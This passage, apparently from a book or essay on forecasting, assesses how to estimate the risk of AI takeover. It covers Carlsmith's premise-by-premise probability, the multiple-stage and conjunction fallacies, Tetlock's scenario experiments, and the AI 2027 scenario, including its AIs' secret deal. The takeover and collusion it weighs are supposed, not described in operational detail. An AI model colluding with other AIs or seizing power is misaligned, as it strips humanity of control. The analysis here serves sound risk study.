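| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

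The multiplication is valid because the probabilities are conditional, but critics object to how people choose them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". People list many stages and avoid probabilities close to 100 percent, so the product is low almost regardless of the subject. They also fail to imagine how different the world would be if the early stages had happened, and they leave out other routes to the same result.

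His example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. A 50 percent chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2 percent chance overall. But a candidate who has survived four stages is much stronger than he looked at the start, so Trump's odds in the last two should have been far higher. Trump won the nomination. But one miss doesn't prove that the method is biased, since a similar calculation would have given low odds to the sixteen other major candidates, who all lost.

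Small changes to the later figures matter. Raising the probability of Carlsmith's third premise to 60 percent, the fourth to 80 and the fifth to 60 brings the total to about 14 percent. A critic who thinks Carlsmith's probabilities are too low should explain why for each premise, as some did. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed the report and put the risk above 77 percent. Kokotajlo, another reviewer, put it at about 65 percent. So dividing the risk into stages doesn't necessarily lead to a low estimate, and most of the disagreement is about AI itself.

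The complaint about missing routes is sound, but it bears more on what the 5 percent figure covers than on whether the figure is correct. Carlsmith estimated the risk from one kind of failure. Someone who wants the total risk from AI has to add the risk from other kinds, such as people using AI to seize power.

Others worry that stories push estimates up. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations that year. Both events together can't be more likely than the break alone, but the average estimates were 0.47 percent for both and 0.14 percent for the break alone. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason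 for it.

*AI 2027* supplies hundreds of such reasons. Lifland said the team hoped a scenario would feel more real to readers than an abstract argument, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. A reader who finishes it more worried should ask which premise now has better evidence. If none does, the story has probably only made the outcome easier to picture.

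It makes more sense to use the list and the story to check each other than to average their results, because their biases don't reliably cancel out. The story can reveal a premise the list left out, such as the AIs' secret deal, and the list can show how many other things have to go wrong before the deal matters.

### Tetlock's experiments with scenarios

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios improve people's forecasts, and described the experiments in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In one, specialists and nonspecialists estimated the chances of several possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec. They then worked through scenarios leading to the different outcomes and estimated again. Tetlock did the same in another experiment about Japan.

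The scenarios made each outcome they described seem more likely. Since only one of the outcomes could happen, their probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but after the exercise they added up to much more. The effect was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes were generally his better forecasters, but they were also better at imagining how a surprising future could come about. The exercise did not improve accuracy, and it tended to make the foxes less accurate because they gave too much weight to dramatic changes that never came.

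This result is a warning to AI forecasters, who tend to pride themselves on open-mindedness, but it depends partly on what happened in two countries. Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by about one percentage point. If the vote had gone the other way, the people who took secession seriously would have looked wise.

A later, larger experiment had more encouraging results. In the first year of a forecasting tournament that American intelligence sponsored from 2011, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to training in scenarios, training in probability, or no training. The scenario training taught people to consider more possible futures, and warned them against overpredicting change and against probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. The probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before and to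 average several estimates. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but the probability training helped more.

Scenarios therefore seem safe to use when someone also checks that the probabilities add up. After walking through *AI 2027*, a group should write down a probability for every outcome it considers possible, including those in which little happens, and make them total 100% before anyone quotes a figure.

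With the gaps in the President's and the General Secretary's rows filled, the racing ending mostly survives the walk-through, although the clear lead it gives one company already looks doubtful. A scenario that survives is coherent, in that each actor could take the next step and would have a reason to. That is enough to refute the claim that no such path exists. Judging how likely this path is, along with all the other paths to the same end, still requires evidence from outside the story.
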